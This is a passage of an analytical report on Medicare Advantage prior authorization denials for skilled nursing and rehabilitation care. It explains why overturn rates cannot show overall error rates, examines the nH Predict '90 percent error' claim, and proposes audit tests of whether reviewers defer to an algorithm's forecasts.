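Among the 19 companies, SNF denial rates ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent. HHS OIG found that overturn rates for IRF denials ranged from 14 to 86 percent. Fierce Healthcare's *OIG: Frequent MA prior authorization denials for long-term care hospitals, inpatient rehab* reports that UnitedHealth denied 66 percent of IRF requests, Humana 54 percent and Aetna 51 percent, while the other 16 companies averaged 41 percent. Sicker members might explain some of these differences, but probably not the full range in SNF denial rates.

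naviHealth processed half of all the SNF requests. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that did the work themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 percent of its appealed denials, which is only slightly above the overall figure.

The inspector general also found that insurers and their contractors denied 40 percent of SNF requests for nursing home residents, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. Some insurers responded that residents could return to their nursing homes and get occasional skilled visits there, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. Others suggested that people who need that much care may be too impaired to take part in daily therapy. That is true of some residents, but a reviewer has to determine whether it is true of each one and also consider maintenance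 therapy.

Even patients who won their appeals had to wait. Appeals for skilled nursing facility care took six days on average, and 17 percent took ten days or more. Patients usually spent that time in the hospital.

Insurers' representatives objected that the data are old. The Better Medicare Alliance, which supports Medicare Advantage, told Fierce Healthcare that health plans had since eliminated about 6.5 million prior authorizations across their markets. That may have reduced the number of denials, but it doesn't explain why insurers reversed nearly every skilled nursing facility denial that patients appealed.

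Across all services, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent, in 2024, according to KFF. Patients and providers appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials appealed. That makes roughly 380,000 reversals and more than 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

### What an overturn rate proves

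Suppose a plan issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal 12 percent of them and win 80 percent of those appeals. Suppose also that every appeal decision is correct.

1. Patients appeal 120 denials.
2. They win 96 of those appeals and lose 24, so at least 96 denials were wrong and at least 24 were right.
3. Nobody has tested the other 880.
4. If all 880 were right, the plan made 96 wrong denials, or 9.6 percent. If all 880 were wrong, it made 976, or 97.6 percent.

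In general, if a is the share of denials that patients appeal and r is the share of those appeals that they win, the share of wrong denials w lies in this range:

a × r ≤ w ≤ 1 − a × (1 − r)

The width of the range is 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate raises both ends of the range without narrowing it. The range is 17 to 99 percent using the inspector general's SNF figures and 9 to 98 percent using KFF's totals for all services.

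Estimating the plan's overall error rate depends on knowing who appeals. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so the denials that go unappealed would be correct more often. But a confused patient with no family nearby may have an excellent case and nobody to help them appeal. If the 880 unappealed denials were wrong half as often as the appealed ones, the overall error rate would be about 45 percent; if they were wrong a quarter as often, it would be about 27 percent.

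An auditor could narrow the range at modest cost by having independent clinicians review a random sample of unappealed denials. If they reviewed 200 and found 60 wrong, the estimated share of wrong denials among all 1,000 would be about 36 percent, plus or minus roughly six points.

The inspector general has already had physicians reread denied requests. According to the PAC MA Coalition, the inspector general's 2022 report found that 13 percent of the prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage plans denied met Medicare's coverage rules. That study covered all kinds of services and predates the 2024 rules, so the rate for post-acute care could be quite different today. But 13 percent is far below the overturn rates of more than 80 percent that KFF found for the same period, and the gap shows that treating an overturn rate as an error rate for all denials is misleading.

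The calculation depends on appeal decisions being correct, and sometimes they aren't. Dolores Millam lost two appeals over her nursing home stay before a judge ordered full payment. A plan may also reverse a denial for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition. KFF points out that a provider's first request may have lacked a document, so the original reviewer could have been right on the evidence she had. KFF also suggests that a plan may prefer to reverse a denial early. If the plan upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there lowers the plan's quality rating.

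Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed skilled nursing facility (SNF) denials. Either its first decisions could almost never be justified on a second review, or the company routinely paid for anyone who appealed. Both explanations reflect badly on the first review, and in both cases patients who never appealed were left without the care. At the inspector general's overall rates, an insurer that issues 100 SNF denials reverses about 17 and avoids paying for the other 83 stays.

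The inspector general concluded from the SNF overturn rate that insurers initially denied medically necessary care to some members, but did not try to estimate how many. HealthDay (2026) reports that investigators could not determine from the data alone how many of the LTCH and IRF denials were inappropriate.

### The "90 percent error rate"

The 90 percent error rate that social media posts and news stories often attribute to nH Predict comes from the *Lokken* lawsuit. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs based the figure on the share of appealed denials that patients won, and they also alleged that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies the lawsuit's central allegations.

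Even if the 0.2 percent appeal rate and the 90 percent success rate are both accurate, we can learn almost nothing from them about the typical denial. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would have appealed 20 and won 18. The other 9,980 could all be right or all be wrong, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 percent to 99.98 percent.

The 90 percent figure also doesn't measure the tool's error, which is the difference between the predicted stay and the number of days a patient needed. If the tool predicted 17 days for a patient who needed 18, its error would be small, but a reviewer who stopped coverage on day 17 would still have made a wrong denial. A forecast could also be off by two weeks without harming anyone if the reviewer ignored it and read the chart.

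The inspector general's 97 percent figure covers SNF admissions in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says naviHealth's coordinators stopped using the nH Predict algorithm for prior authorization in May 2023. If that is true, the figure reflects the work of naviHealth's staff and doesn't show how often the algorithm gets decisions wrong, although LeadingAge and others have cited it as evidence of the algorithm's errors.

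The contract claims in *Lokken* depend on whether physicians made the decisions. A high overturn rate can make people suspect that physicians did not, but proof would have to come from records of how the reviewers worked.

### Testing whether anyone assessed the patient

An auditor needs the plan's internal records to determine whether it considered Joan individually. These include the forecast, the time each reviewer first saw it, the documents each reviewer opened, and every decision to extend or end coverage. With enough cases, the auditor could also look for patterns.

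An auditor can check whether the reasons in a denial letter are specific to the patient. Each letter should cite a recent fact that appears in the patient's chart. A harder test is to remove the patient's name from the letter and ask a clinician to match it to one of five charts from patients with the same diagnosis. If clinicians match letters correctly only about one time in five, they are doing no better than guessing, and the letters contain nothing specific to the patient. Repeat terminations are especially easy to check, because the plan has to state what changed and the therapy notes will show whether it did.

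Software logs can show that a reviewer closed a 40-page chart after 50 seconds. This is strong evidence that she didn't read it, though she may have relied on a nurse's summary. A long review time is much weaker evidence that she did read it, so the list of documents she opened is more useful than the time she took.

In the illustrative group of patients with a forecast of 16.6 days, about 36 percent still needed care after day 17. If a plan extends coverage past the forecast for only 5 percent of such patients, it is probably ending coverage too soon for many of the others. The auditor has to count extensions by coordinators as well as by medical directors, because coordinators can approve the clearest cases themselves. A medical director who rarely overrides the forecast may therefore be seeing the patients who have recovered.

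An auditor can test whether reviewers read the charts by taking old charts, adding one decisive fact to half of them, such as an open wound that needs daily nursing, and mixing them all into the reviewers' training or quality checks. Reviewers who read the charts will approve more of the altered cases than the unaltered ones. The test doesn't affect any real patient's coverage.

A review schedule built around the forecast can by itself produce terminations on the predicted date. Suppose that, in the illustrative group, the plan holds its first careful review just before the forecast date and nobody leaves earlier. About 64 percent of patients will have recovered by day 17, some of them a week or more earlier. Even if every reviewer reads every chart and judges it perfectly, those patients will all lose coverage on the predicted date.

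The plan could hold some reviews on randomly chosen days to separate the effect of the schedule from the reviewers' deference to the forecast. The share of patients who have recovered rises gradually over a stay, from about 60 percent on day 16 to 67 percent on day 18 in the illustrative group. Reviewers who rely on the charts should therefore find slightly more patients ready on day 18. If reviewers end coverage for 60 percent of the patients they see on day 16 and 90 percent of those they see on day 18, the increase is too large for recovery to explain, and the forecast is probably the reason. A hundred reviews on each day would be enough to detect a difference that large.

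For these extra reviews, the plan could record the reviewer's answer without changing the patient's coverage until the next scheduled date. An outside clinician could also read the same charts without seeing the forecast. If she finds a similar jump at day 17, the gradual curve may leave out something about the patients, such as a facility that schedules discharges for that day.

No regulator is known to have run such a test on a post-acute prediction tool. In *Lokken*, UnitedHealth must produce staff evaluations and reviewers' names, which could support the simpler checks.

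### What CMS audits and publishes

CMS has audited plans' compliance with the 2024 coverage rules. According to the PAC MA Coalition, its first review found that plans generally followed the new requirements but fell short in making timely and accurate decisions and in giving patients and providers the information they need to appeal. The coalition's provider members have an interest in stressing these shortcomings. "General adherence" is also a loose standard for a duty owed to each patient. Even in a plan with correct written policies and trained staff, reviewers may follow an algorithm's forecast in borderline cases.

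CMS's 2023 coverage rule also required each plan to have a utilization management committee, under 42 CFR 422.137. The plan's medical director leads it, and most members must be practicing physicians, at least one of them independent of the plan. The committee must review the plan's prior authorization and other utilization management policies every year. It is well placed to ask whether reviewers see the forecast before they read the chart, or whether coordinators' evaluations depend on matching it, but its task is to approve policies, and the rule doesn't require it to examine individual denials. If the 1 percent target alleged in *Lokken* existed only in a manager's spreadsheet, a committee that read only the written policies would have missed it.

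In 2024 CMS also required the committees to compare prior authorization results for members with low incomes or disabilities against those for other members, and required plans to publish the analysis on their websites (Coalition to Preserve Rehabilitation, 2024). The comparison could show that a plan denies disabled members more often, as the inspector general found for nursing home residents. FinanceBuzz reports that CMS has since announced it won't enforce the requirement.

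Plans regularly send CMS figures that combine all services under a contract, which usually covers several plans, so a low denial rate for scans can hide a high one for rehabilitation. CMS began a pilot this year to collect data by plan and type of service, and it expects to require these data from all plans beginning in 2027. KFF expects it to take several years for those data to become available. The inspector general also wants CMS to collect a record of each request, with the type of service and the name of any contractor. CMS neither accepted nor rejected that recommendation, and its next update is due in December 2026.

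Continued-stay review is the largest gap in the evidence. The inspector general's SNF report covers only requests for admission, although LeadingAge says that facilities submit another two to four requests during an average stay. When KFF Health News asked CMS several years ago how many people had lost nursing home coverage partway through a stay and how many had won it back, the agency had no data. Yet UnitedHealth says nH Predict is still used in continued-stay review. To connect the tool to these decisions, CMS would need to know each patient's predicted discharge date, the date of every termination notice, the result of any appeal, and whether the reviewer saw the prediction before deciding.
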